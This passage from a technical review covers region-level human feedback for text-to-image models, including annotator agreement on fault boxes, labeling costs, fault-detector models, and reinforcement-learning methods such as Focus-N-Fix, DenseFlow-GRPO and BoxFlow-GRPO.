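|---|---|---|
| Whether the image has any such fault (F1) | 0.792 | 0.712 |
| Boxes that overlap by at least 10% (F1) | 0.462 | 0.563 |
| Boxes that overlap by at least 50% (F1) | 0.278 | 0.409 |

If the original annotators and the new ones each draw 100 artifact boxes, only about 28 find a partner at the 50% threshold.

This is partly because the threshold is strict for small faults. If two people each draw a box of 50 by 50 pixels on a picture 1,024 pixels wide, and one box is 10 pixels further right and 10 pixels lower than the other, the overlap is 47% and the boxes don't match. If one person boxes the fingers (50 by 50 pixels) and another the whole hand (80 by 80), the overlap is 39%, although both have found the same fault.

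Imprecise drawing can't explain all of the disagreement. Even at the 10% threshold, which allows for most differences in outline, 54 of the 100 artifact boxes have no match. Some of these could be cases where one person drew a single box around a hand and another drew a separate box around each finger. Many of the others probably mark something that the other person didn't notice or didn't consider a fault.

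The first row of the table also shows disagreement between annotators. The new annotators found at least one artifact in 23% of the images in which the original annotators had found none. The F1 of 0.792 is also weaker than it sounds, because someone who answered "yes" every time would score 0.74 if about 59% of the test images contain artifacts, as in the full dataset.

Sheng and colleagues report much better agreement on whether an image has a defect. At least four people judged each image, and they agreed immediately in 92.3% of cases. The images come from 15 generators, some of them old, and may contain more obvious faults. *Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation* reports agreement above 95% between the majority vote and an expert check, but this figure could be high even if individual annotators often disagreed with each other.

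People's misalignment boxes match more often than their artifact boxes, but they are also much larger, and large boxes overlap more easily. If a dog is missing from a picture, two people may each box most of the picture, and their boxes will match although neither person has located anything. The higher match rate therefore doesn't mean that misalignments are easier to locate.

F1 can be high even at Zhang and colleagues' stricter threshold of 50%. For *TargetFinder* (2026), three people drew new boxes around the buttons and other controls in screenshots, and the average F1 at that threshold ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 on nine of the images. Buttons have sharp edges, and the annotators didn't have to judge whether a button was bad enough to mark.

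### How both findings can hold

The brush study found an α of 0.82 for artifacts, and the boxes in SDG-30K had an F1 of 0.278. These results are compatible because α compared the amount of damage, while F1 counts each fault equally.

Suppose two annotators both mark an obvious third arm that covers 5% of a picture. One also marks a blurred ear and a crooked button, while the other marks a warped cup and an odd shadow. Each of these smaller faults covers 0.2% of the picture. Both annotators have marked 5.4% in total, so they agree perfectly on the amount, but only one of their three boxes matches, which gives an F1 of 0.33.

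If this example is typical, people mostly agree on serious faults and differ on minor ones. The example heatmaps in the brush study fit that explanation, but it needs a direct test, such as computing the F1 score for high-importance faults only. The annotators and prompts also differed, with six specialists judging images from prompts that often cause artifacts and the SDG-30K annotators working on more ordinary prompts. The generators are a less likely explanation because both studies used FLUX.2-dev and Z-Image-Turbo.

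The result about location matters more for training because region-level feedback changes the reward at particular cells of the latent grid. One annotator's box is a noisy predictor of what a second person would mark. An average over several people should be more reliable because the faults that everyone notices stand out. Liang and colleagues average their heatmaps this way, but they report agreement only for the scores, not for the points or words.

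### What the labels cost

The studies report time rather than money.

| Dataset | Labels | Reported time | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| RichHF-18K | Points, words and four scores from each of three people | About 3,000 hours for 18,000 images | 10 minutes |
| SDG-30K | Boxes, types and short reasons | About 1,085 hours for 30,096 images | 2 minutes 10 seconds |
| Gecko | Word labels, ratings, yes/no questions and choices | 2,675 hours for about 108,000 answers | 89 seconds per answer |

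At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, RichHF-18K would have cost about $45,000, or $2.50 per image, and SDG-30K about $16,000, or 54 cents per image. These figures leave out training, software and management.

Most of the difference comes from having three people annotate every RichHF-18K image. Each of them spent about 200 seconds per image, compared with 130 seconds for SDG-30K, even though points are faster to place than boxes. The RichHF-18K annotators also had to label words and give four scores, while Gemini supplied the importance scores for SDG-30K. The number of things annotators have to fill in therefore seems to affect the time more than whether they mark regions with points or boxes. According to Wiles and colleagues, labelling every word of a prompt takes only about 30 seconds longer than giving one rating.

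With a fixed budget, a developer must choose between more images and more people per image. The time spent on SDG-30K would have been enough for three independent sets of boxes on about 10,000 images. In the brush study, agreement became stable with about four annotators, but this again refers to the marked area. Nobody knows how many people are needed for a stable map of where the faults are, but the number could well be higher, since two people's boxes so rarely match.

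## Models that predict faulty regions and words

People have marked faults on tens of thousands of generated images, but reinforcement learning produces new images at every update and needs feedback on all of them. The SDG-30K annotators took about 130 seconds per image, and at that pace marking a million images would take roughly 36,000 hours. Developers therefore train a model on the human marks and use its predictions instead, just as they train reward models on human choices. The model can output a heatmap, a list of boxes or a judgment on each part of the prompt, and each format suits some faults better than others.

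### RAHF: heatmaps and a rewritten prompt

Liang and colleagues trained a model called Rich Automatic Human Feedback (RAHF) on 16,000 images from RichHF-18K. It takes an image and its prompt and predicts everything the annotators supplied: a heatmap of artifacts, a heatmap of misalignments, four scores and the misaligned words.

A vision transformer splits the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. The words of the prompt become tokens too. The model joins the two lists and passes them through self-attention layers, where every token can take in information from every other. The token for a patch that shows a black cat can therefore take in information from the word "yellow" in the prompt.

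Three output heads use the result. The heatmap head puts the image tokens back into their original grid and enlarges it into a map with a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel. The score head reduces the same grid to one number. The third head repeats the prompt and adds a suffix to each word that the image misrepresents. If the prompt is "a yellow cat" and the image shows a black cat, the output is "a yellow_0 cat".

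The heatmap and score heads each serve several tasks, so the output is selected by a short instruction in front of the prompt, such as "implausibility heatmap". In a version with a separate head for every output and no instruction, the correlation between predicted and human artifact heatmaps was 0.425, compared with 0.556 for the version with instructions. Liang and colleagues think this happened because the shared features were a compromise between too many tasks.

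The correlation compares two maps pixel by pixel. If each map has one solid mark of the same small size, the correlation roughly equals the share of each mark that overlaps the other. RAHF's correlation of 0.556 for artifacts is therefore equivalent to such marks overlapping by a little over half. For misalignments it is only 0.212, equivalent to an overlap of about a fifth. Both figures exclude images on which nobody marked a fault of that type.

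RAHF also misses most of the misaligned words. Its precision is 61% and its recall 34%, so if annotators marked 100 words, it would flag about 56, and 34 of those would be correct. For "Two cats watering roses in a greenhouse", the annotators marked "two", "watering" and "greenhouse", and RAHF missed "watering". When RAHF doesn't flag a word, that is only weak evidence that the image shows it correctly.

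### ImageDoctor: locate, reason, then score

Guo and colleagues built ImageDoctor on a much stronger base, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL-3B). ImageDoctor first outputs boxes around regions that may be faulty, then describes what is wrong in them and how good the image is overall, and finally gives the four scores.

A VLM outputs text, so ImageDoctor needs a small decoder to produce heatmaps. The VLM ends its answer with one marker for artifacts and one for misalignments. Each marker's vector carries information from the image, the prompt and the written reasoning. The decoder combines that vector with the image features and enlarges the result into a heatmap.

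RichHF-18K has no written reasoning, so Guo and colleagues drew boxes around the bright areas of the human heatmaps and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write explanations that fit the human labels. They trained ImageDoctor on these examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate scores, accurate heatmaps and well-placed boxes. Boxes counted as well placed if they covered the marked areas, included little else and did not overlap.

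| Model | Average score correlation | Artifact heatmap | Misalignment heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAHF | 0.586 | 0.556 | 0.212 |
| ImageDoctor's VLM, no boxes or reasoning | 0.655 | 0.532 | 0.165 |
| With boxes and reasoning | 0.720 | 0.558 | 0.224 |
| After reinforcement learning (final) | 0.741 | 0.571 | 0.225 |

The scores improved a great deal, but the heatmaps barely improved. Nearly half of the improvement in scores came from the stronger VLM alone. Writing boxes first mainly helped with misalignments. Without that step, the heatmap correlation in the third row would be 0.160 instead of 0.224.

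The contrast is sharpest for match to the prompt, where the score correlation rose from 0.474 to 0.808 while the heatmap result stayed at about 0.22. ImageDoctor can evidently judge how badly an image departs from its prompt, but it can't predict where the annotators would click. The main cause is more likely to be inconsistency in the human misalignment marks than the decoder, since the same decoder reaches 0.571 on artifacts.

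### The SDG detector: a list of separate faults

For SDG-30K, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter VLM, to list the faulty regions of an image instead of predicting heatmaps. Each entry has the coordinates of a box, the type of fault (artifact or misalignment), a short reason and an importance from 1 to 100. A VLM can write such a list as ordinary text, so it doesn't need a separate decoder.

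This is the detector that boxed an entire ballerina because she was upright instead of upside down. After a written analysis of that image, it listed four faults:

| Type | Reason, shortened | Share of the image | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | Fused fingers on the raised hand | 0.2% | 22 |
| Artifact | Blurry, malformed fingers on the other hand | 0.2% | 22 |
| Artifact | Slightly warped eyes and mouth | 0.3% | 32 |
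| Misalignment | She is upright, not upside down | 34% | 95 |

Zhang and colleagues first trained the detector to imitate the human boxes and reasoning written by Gemini 3 Pro. They gave Gemini the human boxes and told it to write as if it had found the faults itself, so the reasoning explains answers it had been given. They also randomly shifted each box coordinate by up to 1% of the image's width or height, so that the detector would not learn exact edges that another annotator would have drawn differently.

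They then used GRPO, sampling eight answers per image. Box placement made up 60% of the reward, the reason 25% and the importance 15%. The comparison with other models and with people uses the F1 score for boxes that overlap by at least half:

| Who draws the boxes | Artifact boxes (F1) | Misalignment boxes (F1) | Artifact-free images left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.035 | 0.292 | 12% |
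| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.200 | 0.307 | 8% |
| SDG detector, imitation only | 0.255 | 0.376 | 70% |
| SDG detector, after GRPO | 0.263 | 0.387 | 56% |
| Human re-annotators | 0.278 | 0.409 | 77% |

The last column shows the most practical difference between the models. Gemini 3 Pro reported at least one artifact in 92% of the images in which the original annotators had found none. Neither GPT-5.4 nor Gemini was trained on these labels, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well they could do with such training. But it does show that asking a general-purpose VLM for a list of faults is a poor substitute for using a trained detector.

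The SDG detector comes close to the human figures, which measure how well a second group of people reproduced the first group's boxes. A model trained on the first group's habits could exceed these figures, so they are not the upper bound that Zhang and colleagues describe. A version of the detector that wrote no reasoning exceeded the human figure on artifacts, with an F1 of 0.288. Its F1 on misalignments was 0.352, lower than that of the version with reasoning, so written reasoning seems to help with checking the prompt and may get in the way of spotting artifacts.

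GRPO raised F1 by about 0.01 but lowered the score on artifact-free images by 14 percentage points. The reward may explain both changes. On an image without faults, an empty list receives 0.3 for placement and a false alarm receives −0.3. On a faulty image, an empty list receives −0.8. If a rough box on a real fault would receive 0.3, drawing it has a higher expected reward than leaving the list empty whenever the chance of a fault is above about 35%, so the detector learns to mark doubtful cases. GRPO also took 36 hours on 16 GPUs, compared with two hours for imitation.

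### A test on another dataset

Zhang and colleagues also compared the SDG detector with ImageDoctor on the RichHF-18K test images. Only ImageDoctor had been trained on that dataset. The comparison measured only whether the models correctly detected the presence of each fault type in an image. Because ImageDoctor produces heatmaps, an image counted as faulty if its heatmap rose above a threshold.

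| Model | Artifact recall | Artifact F1 | Misalignment recall | Misalignment F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageDoctor, threshold 0.10 | 0.939 | 0.952 | 0.143 | 0.250 |
| ImageDoctor, threshold 0.33 | 0.762 | 0.856 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| SDG detector | 0.698 | 0.812 | 0.500 | 0.655 |

Much of the large gap on misalignments may come from the threshold. ImageDoctor learns its heatmaps by minimising squared error, which is lowest when the model predicts the average of the possible answers. If annotators are equally likely to click any of ten places, the best map has a value of 0.1 at each, which is below the threshold of 0.33 even when the image is certain to be misaligned. ImageDoctor's score for match to the prompt, which correlates well with human scores, would have been a fairer test of whether it can detect misaligned images.

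Both models may also have lower F1 scores than a program that labels every image faulty. According to Liang and colleagues, annotators marked artifacts on 926 of the 995 test images and misalignments on 851. If Zhang and colleagues counted the same images as faulty, that program would have an F1 of 0.964 for artifacts and 0.922 for misalignments. The test supports the claim that the SDG detector finds mismatches on unfamiliar images that ImageDoctor's heatmaps miss, but it doesn't measure whether either model locates them correctly.

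Results on a separate dataset, AGIDefect-4K, confirm that faults remain hard to locate even with precise outlines. Sheng and colleagues used the dataset to train a 4-billion-parameter VLM with an added component that outlines regions pixel by pixel. The model's quality scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but its outlines reached an F1 of only 0.369. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random faulty image as more suspicious than a random flawless one, was 0.65. The best general-purpose VLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an AUC of 0.49, and most others were between 0.23 and 0.38. Sheng and colleagues attribute these low scores to a bias towards one answer, but a model that always gave the same answer would score 0.5, so scores well below that suggest a problem with the measurement.

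### Judging the prompt piece by piece

Some predictors start from the prompt and identify the words that don't match the image. In *Mismatch Quest*, an early example, Gordon, Bitton and colleagues (2023) avoided human labelling by creating the errors themselves. They took an image with a correct caption and had a language model change one detail of the caption, such as "a glass of blue liquid" to "a glass of red liquid". The language model also wrote an explanation of the mismatch, the wrong phrase ("red liquid") and a label for what the image shows ("blue liquid"). The object detector Grounding DINO then drew a box around whatever matched that label.

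After automatic filtering, about 3 million training examples remained. Of 300 checked by hand, 91% were good. Gordon and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLI models to write the explanation, the wrong phrase and the box in one answer. The largest, PaLI-X, was right 79% of the time about whether a caption matched its image. Human raters accepted 80.1% of the phrases it marked as wrong but only 63.5% of its boxes.

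Each training example was made with one error, so the model often reports only one when an image has several. Nearly every error in the training data has something visible to draw a box around, so when a caption mentions a dog that isn't in the picture, the model may draw the box around something else, such as a horse.

In *REVEALER*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on EvalMuse-40K, a dataset whose annotators judged whether each element of a prompt was right or wrong in the generated image. For each element, the model outputs a bounding box, then an explanation, and then a score from 0 to 1. The training boxes came from Grounding DINO and the explanations from GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 5,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning on about 20,000 that it still got wrong.

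| Method | EvalMuse-40K accuracy | RichHF-18K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 65.9% | 70.7% |
| FGA-BLIP2, trained on EvalMuse-40K | 76.8% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, answering questions about the prompt | 81.3% | 80.8% |
| REVEALER without boxes | 80.1% | 79.6% |
| REVEALER | 85.3% | 86.1% |

REVEALER had no training on RichHF-18K, so the last column is good evidence that it generalises. But its 86.1% accuracy doesn't show that it finds far more wrong words than RAHF, because accuracy is high whenever most words are correct. If 15% of words were wrong, RAHF's precision and recall would also give an accuracy of about 87%. The EvalMuse-40K result is more informative because errors are common in that dataset.

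The boxes help REVEALER only when they are in the right place. In a test against hand-drawn boxes, its verdicts were 89.6% accurate when its box overlapped the hand-drawn one by at least half and 76.3% accurate when it didn't. Accuracy was 81.2% with no box, higher than with a misplaced one, although elements without a box may also differ in difficulty.

Shi and colleagues raised the confidence threshold for Grounding DINO's training boxes, which left more elements without one. The share of abstract elements with no box rose from 12.4% to 53.0%, and REVEALER's accuracy on abstract elements rose from 80.5% to 84.7%. Its accuracy on concrete elements rose by only 0.9 points.

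### Why mismatches are harder to locate

Artifacts are visible in the image alone. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, an ordinary image network, as a baseline, and it reached a correlation of 0.506 on artifact heatmaps, not far below RAHF. To detect a mismatch between image and prompt, a predictor has to read the prompt, find the part of the image that each word refers to and compare the two, and it can fail at any of these steps.

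When an image omits something from the prompt, there may be no single correct heatmap to predict. For the prompt "A snake on a mushroom", the generator drew a mushroom and no snake. Annotators following the RichHF-18K guidelines would click the missing word and leave the image unmarked. But in the example that Liang and colleagues published on Google's research blog, the human heatmap highlights the top of the mushroom, where the snake should have been. Both answers are reasonable. If annotators switch between them, no predictor can match the labels consistently. Liang and colleagues say that, of all their labels, the misalignment heatmaps most need improvement.

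Recognising a mismatch and locating it also seem to be separate skills. In *GAVEL*, Gao, Hashimoto and Saito (2026) had models explain mismatches between images and their descriptions and draw a box around the evidence. GPT-5's explanations scored 70 out of 100, but only 17.4% of its boxes overlapped the human ones by at least half. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-30B, explained the errors less well (62) but placed more boxes correctly (22.8%). Fine-tuning on human labels raised another model's share of correct boxes from 12.1% to 30.2%, but its explanation score only from 54 to 58. The models' boxes were usually about the right size, so the errors were mostly in position. GPT-5 graded the explanations, which could favour its own.

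In the SDG-30K test, every model had a higher F1 on misalignments than on artifacts, and so did the human re-annotators. Misalignments probably scored higher because their boxes, such as the one around the whole ballerina, are much larger, and not because they were located more precisely.

### How prediction errors could affect training

Random errors mostly slow training. If a detector misses half of all malformed hands at random, malformed hands still receive more penalties than good ones, and the generator can learn the difference over enough images.

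A predictor's systematic errors can mislead the generator trained on its output. The annotators of RichHF-18K marked faces and hands more often than necessary, and Zhang and colleagues found that ImageDoctor's heatmaps often highlight faces and hands that look correct. Training against such a map would reward a generator for hiding hands, even well-drawn ones. Faults that a predictor consistently misses are also a risk, because training won't discourage the generator from making more of them. Given its recall, RAHF would miss about two thirds of the misaligned words.

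False alarms become a bigger problem as the generator improves. In SDG-30K, about 41% of images have no artifact, but the SDG detector after GRPO marks an artifact in 44% of these. Out of 100 images, it would mark about 18 that the annotators considered free of artifacts, compared with 59 that have real ones. If a better generator produced 90 artifact-free images out of 100 and the detector's false-alarm rate stayed the same, it would wrongly mark about 40 images and correctly mark at most 10. Some of these alarms may be justified, since the human re-annotators also found artifacts in some of the images labeled clean. The version trained only by imitation would wrongly mark about 27 of the 90, so a developer with a strong generator might prefer it despite its slightly less accurate boxes.

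## Training the generator with region-level feedback

Predicted marks are useful for RLHF only if training on them improves the generator's images. The team behind RichHF-18K ran an early test on Muse, a Google model that generates images by filling in masked pieces. Most of the dataset's images came from Stable Diffusion models, which work differently. Muse generated eight images for each of 12,564 prompts, and RAHF, the model trained on the annotations, scored them. The team then fine-tuned Muse on the highest-scoring image for each prompt if its score passed a fixed threshold.

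Six people compared pictures from the fine-tuned Muse and the original on 100 new prompts, without knowing which model had made which picture. They found the fine-tuned model's picture more plausible in 51.8% of comparisons and less plausible in 16.8%. The filter used only RAHF's plausibility score, so the result supports asking people about plausibility separately from overall preference, but it doesn't test region marks.

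The team used heatmaps only to repair finished pictures. They turned the bright areas of RAHF's artifact heatmap into a mask, used Muse to redraw the masked area several times, and kept the version with the highest plausibility score. The published examples look better, but the team didn't measure the improvement. The repairs also didn't change Muse, so it would make the same faults in its next picture.

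Zhang and colleagues tested a similar repair. They gave GPT-Image-1.5, an OpenAI image editor, a picture with the SDG detector's boxes drawn on it and a written description of each fault. In 873 blind comparisons, people preferred this repair to one based on ImageDoctor's heatmaps 11.0% of the time and preferred the heatmap version 3.9% of the time. Against an editor that received only the caption, the figures were 10.3% and 2.8%. People saw no difference in the remaining comparisons, which made up at least 85% in both cases. The written descriptions may also have helped, so the improvement can't be attributed to the boxes alone.

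### Fixing one region and leaving the rest alone

Repair adds extra steps every time someone makes a picture. Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Focus-N-Fix*, instead train the generator to avoid the fault in the first place. They build on DRaFT, the method that sends the reward's gradient back through the denoising steps. The original generator and the one in training both start from the same noise and prompt c, and produce pictures I₀ and I. A detector marks the faulty region of I₀, and training maximises:

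r(I, c) − β · ‖(1 − M) ⊙ (I₀ − I)‖

The mask M is 1 in the faulty region and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies matching pixels, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squares. Only changes outside the region incur a reward penalty. The mask is needed only during training.

Suppose the fault is a six-fingered hand 64 pixels across in a picture of 512 by 512, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Xing and colleagues set β to 0.001 for artifacts. Changing every colour value outside the hand by 0.1 then incurs a penalty of 0.088, while redrawing the hand itself incurs none. A new composition that changes the rest of the picture this much is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the plausibility score, which also runs from 0 to 1, by more than 0.088.

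The experiment on artifacts used a model trained on rich human feedback for both the reward and the mask. A second experiment, which aimed to reduce unwanted sexual content, used an ordinary image classifier for the reward. Its mask came from the classifier's gradient, which shows the pixels that most affect the score, so no human had to mark regions.

Eleven people compared each new picture with the original from Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 100 prompts per experiment. A picture counted as better or worse only with a margin of three votes.

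| Training | Target fault reduced | Target fault worse | Other qualities worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts, DRaFT | 54% | 23% | 23% |
| Artifacts, Focus-N-Fix | 56% | 7% | 7% |
| Sexual content, DRaFT | 59% | 11% | 52% |
| Sexual content, Focus-N-Fix | 69% | 1% | 26% |

"Other qualities" means match to the prompt in the artifact experiment, and match to the prompt or artifacts in the other experiment. In the artifact experiment, Focus-N-Fix and DRaFT fixed about the same number of pictures, and Focus-N-Fix's main benefit was doing less damage. DRaFT sometimes removed a difficult detail, such as the lettering on a coffee mug, instead of correcting it.

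The choice of prompts probably helped DRaFT. Xing and colleagues picked prompts whose original picture had an obvious fault. DRaFT often produces a quite different picture, and a new picture will tend to look better than one selected for being bad. Focus-N-Fix stays close to the original picture, so it benefits less.

A bigger problem is that the DRaFT baseline had no penalty for changing the picture. A closeness penalty without a mask would also favour local repairs. In the example above, changing the hand's colour values by 0.3 would incur a penalty of 0.033, still much less than the 0.089 for changing the whole picture by 0.1. The human evaluation did not include a baseline with this penalty, so some of the benefit may come from staying close to the original rather than from information about where the fault is.

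Another comparison in the same study tests the mask more directly. It uses reward guidance, which adjusts each picture as it forms, using the reward's gradient, without changing the generator's weights. When the adjustments were restricted to the faulty region, 15% of pictures matched their prompts less well, compared with 22% without the mask. The mask didn't improve repairs. Artifacts improved in 24% of pictures with it and 28% without it, and got worse in 21% either way. The mask's main benefit was again fewer side effects, though it also reduced the total amount of change.

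Focus-N-Fix is also limited by its reliance on masks. When a dog is missing from the picture, there is no obvious region to redraw, and a dull style affects the whole picture. For global qualities such as style, Xing and colleagues suggest setting the mask to 1 everywhere, which makes the method the same as DRaFT, and then fixing local faults in a second round of training. They also show examples from newer generators, but the human evaluation covers only Stable Diffusion 1.4.

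### DenseFlow-GRPO: an advantage for each location

Focus-N-Fix still gives the picture one score and uses location only to limit changes. DenseFlow-GRPO, which Guo and colleagues introduced together with ImageDoctor, instead lets the reward vary across the picture. It extends Flow-GRPO, in which every cell of a picture's latent grid gets the same advantage. For the cell at row h and column w of picture i, the new reward and advantage are:

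R_D,i(h, w) = R_i + R_P,i(h, w)

A_i(h, w) = (R_D,i(h, w) − group mean at that cell) / (group standard deviation at that cell)

R is the ordinary score for the whole picture, and R_P is a local reward based on the heatmap. If R_P is lower at a malformed hand than in the sky, the hand gets a lower advantage.

Guo and colleagues use the whole picture's GRPO probability ratio for every cell, but apply each cell's advantage through that cell's own probability. They found this more stable than calculating a separate ratio for each cell.

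The experiment trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,300 iterations and tested it on DrawBench prompts. CLIPScore in the table is CLIP's estimate of how well a picture matches its prompt.

| Training reward | ImageReward | CLIPScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.818 | 0.951 | 2.903 |
| PickScore | 1.002 | 0.941 | 2.940 |
| Scores from RichHF-18K's model | 0.879 | 0.944 | 2.921 |
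| ImageDoctor, scores only | 1.029 | 0.956 | 2.960 |
| ImageDoctor, scores and heatmaps | 1.100 | 0.969 | 3.000 |

The last two rows use the same reward model, so comparing them is the closest thing to a direct test of whether heatmaps help a text-to-image generator. All three scores were higher with heatmaps. The gain over the original model was about a third larger in ImageReward and about 70% larger in UnifiedReward.

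The differences still correspond to only a slight human preference. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.071 in ImageReward would win about 52% of comparisons. The paper's abstract reports a 10% improvement over scalar rewards, which seems to compare 1.100 with PickScore's 1.002. That figure also includes the benefit of ImageDoctor's better scores.

It is also unclear what the experiment tested because, according to Zhang and colleagues, the public DenseFlow-GRPO code doesn't calculate an advantage for each cell. It calculates one advantage for the whole picture and multiplies each cell's contribution by 1 − H, where H is the heatmap's value in that cell. Faulty regions therefore have less influence on training, whether the picture as a whole is good or bad.

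This can work against the purpose of the method. In the earlier GRPO example of four portraits of a violinist, pictures B and D have six-fingered hands and advantages of +0.45 and −1.34. If the heatmap has a value of 0.8 at those hands, the mask shrinks the advantages there to +0.09 and −0.27. The combined penalty on six fingers falls from 0.89 to 0.18. D's good background still gets the full −1.34, so training discourages the background more than the hand.

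If the published results came from this code, they are not evidence that using a separate advantage at each location helps, and the reason for the improvement is unclear. For example, masking might help by removing noisy regions from training.

### BoxFlow-GRPO: penalties inside boxes

Zhang and colleagues developed BoxFlow-GRPO to give each cell its own reward and advantage. It starts from a whole-picture score R, which comes from UnifiedReward-2.0 in their experiments, and subtracts penalties wherever the SDG detector draws a box:

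R_D(h, w) = R − 0.5 · σ_R · W_art(h, w) − 0.05 · σ_R · W_mis(h, w)

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of R within the group of eight pictures. W_art is the highest importance among the artifact boxes that cover the cell, divided by 100, or zero if there are none. W_mis is defined the same way for misalignment boxes. Misalignment boxes are on average about ten times as large as artifact boxes, so their coefficient is one tenth as large, which makes the total penalties for the two types roughly equal.

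The detector's output for the upright ballerina, who should have been upside down, gives this reward map:

| Part of the picture | Boxes that cover it, with importance | Penalty in units of σ_R |
|---|---|---|
| Background | None | 0 |
| Body | Wrong pose (95) | 0.048 |
| Fingers | Wrong pose (95), malformed fingers (22) | 0.158 |
| Face | Wrong pose (95), warped features (32) | 0.208 |

The wrong pose is the most important fault but has the smallest penalty per cell. Its box covers 34% of the picture, so it still accounts for most of the total penalty.

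In the violinist example, suppose the hands are in the same cells in all four pictures and the detector gives the six-fingered hands an importance of 80. With a σ_R of 0.224, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.224 × 0.8, or about 0.09.

| Picture | Hands | Reward elsewhere | Advantage elsewhere | Reward at the hands | Advantage at the hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 0.90 | +1.34 | 0.90 | +1.40 |
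| B | Six fingers | 0.70 | +0.45 | 0.61 | +0.22 |
| C | Correct | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0.50 | −0.22 |
| D | Six fingers | 0.30 | −1.34 | 0.21 | −1.40 |

The combined advantage of the two six-fingered hands falls from −0.89 under Flow-GRPO to −1.17, so the combined push against them is about 30% stronger. But B's hand still has a positive advantage, so training still makes it more likely. Even an importance of 100 would give a penalty of only 0.11, and B's advantage turns negative only when the penalty exceeds 0.2. With these coefficients, the boxes modify the whole-picture score but often don't outweigh it.

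### Results on FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image

Zhang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev for 500 steps and tested it on DrawBench. P(real) is the probability that an image is real, as estimated by Forensic-Chat, a detector of AI-generated images. DeQA measures image quality.

| Method | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | DeQA | P(real) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.84 | 0.912 | 11.75 | 0.876 | 0.211 | n/a |
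| DenseFlow-GRPO | 22.88 | 0.945 | 11.57 | 0.864 | 0.199 | −1.0% |
| BoxFlow-GRPO | 22.91 | 0.915 | 12.14 | 0.877 | 0.228 | +2.4% |

Only BoxFlow-GRPO improved all five measures. Flow-GRPO lowered P(real) to 0.149 when trained on UnifiedReward-2.0 and to 0.201 when trained on ImageDoctor's scores. Zhang and colleagues observed that the baseline methods tended to drift towards illustration or anime.

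P(real) rose by 8.1%, which accounts for two thirds of BoxFlow-GRPO's total change. Without P(real), the average change is about +1.0% for BoxFlow-GRPO and +0.2% for DenseFlow-GRPO. The two methods also used different scorers and detectors, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the boxes or of separate advantages.

The test prompts also influenced the settings. Zhang and colleagues tried three coefficients for misalignments and measured each on the same DrawBench prompts. The average changes were +0.7%, +2.4% and +1.3%, and the table shows the best of the three. The realism result is more reliable, since P(real) was higher than the original model's with every setting.

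They repeated the experiment on Qwen-Image, a different generator, with 1,200 training steps:

| Method | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | DeQA | P(real) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.03 | 0.969 | 10.90 | 0.843 | 0.230 | n/a |
| Flow-GRPO, UnifiedReward-2.0 | 23.62 | 0.923 | 12.65 | 0.868 | 0.177 | −1.2% |
| DenseFlow-GRPO | 23.14 | 0.941 | 11.07 | 0.764 | 0.195 | −5.1% |
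| BoxFlow-GRPO | 23.16 | 0.965 | 11.05 | 0.852 | 0.237 | +1.1% |

BoxFlow-GRPO again has the best average, but here only because of P(real). Without it, Flow-GRPO averages +4.3% and BoxFlow-GRPO +0.7%. By PickScore's formula, a user would prefer Flow-GRPO's picture to BoxFlow-GRPO's about 61% of the time. Flow-GRPO's high scores may be reward hacking that P(real) detects, which would fit the drift towards anime. But P(real) is a questionable target too, because a detector may respond to traces that no viewer would notice, and realism is the wrong goal when the prompt asks for a cartoon.

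### The missing scalar control

The two rows for UnifiedReward-2.0 on Qwen-Image show the effect of adding the SDG detector to the same base reward, but not whether the feedback from its boxes needs to be applied at particular locations. The detector supplies new information about faults, which a single number can also include. When Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward, which gives one number per picture, realism ratings from GPT-4o also rose.

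Zhang and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which would subtract the same penalty from the score of the whole picture. Such a control would need careful design, because averaging the reward map would give small faults almost no effect. A six-fingered hand with an importance of 80 that covers 1.6% of the picture would lower the average by only 0.006 standard deviations. A fair control would need its own coefficient, tuned as carefully as the regional ones. It could, for instance, subtract an amount that depends on the most important fault in the picture.

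If such a control matched BoxFlow-GRPO, developers would still want a good fault detector, but they could train the generator on a single score. If BoxFlow-GRPO did clearly better, some of its improvement would come from using the faults' locations in training.

### Comparing a hand with a curtain

BoxFlow-GRPO compares each cell with the same cell in other pictures, but pictures made from one prompt can have different layouts. Suppose B has its malformed hand where A has a curtain, C has a wall and D has a violin, all without faults. The penalty on B's hand lowers the group mean at that place, and A's advantage there rises from +1.34 to +1.49, so training reinforces A's curtain more strongly.

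This is probably less harmful than it looks. The group mean is a baseline, and in reinforcement learning a poor baseline mostly adds noise to the training updates without changing their average. B's hand still loses reward for its own fault, while the curtain's extra credit is accidental and should largely cancel out over many groups. Dividing by the standard deviation complicates this argument, and even if it holds, the extra noise means that training needs more pictures.

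The detector draws its boxes on the finished picture, but training applies the resulting map to all the denoising steps, including early ones in which the hand does not yet have a fixed position. Even in later steps, each cell of the latent grid depends on information from other cells, so the cause of a bad hand may lie partly outside the box. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes boxes correspond meaningfully to places in the grid.

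Image editing avoids much of the layout problem because all the candidates start from the same source picture. *SpatialFlow-GRPO* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) goes further by comparing regions by label instead of position. If the instruction is to make a shirt red and add a tree, it compares the shirts across results with each other, and likewise the trees, wherever they appear.

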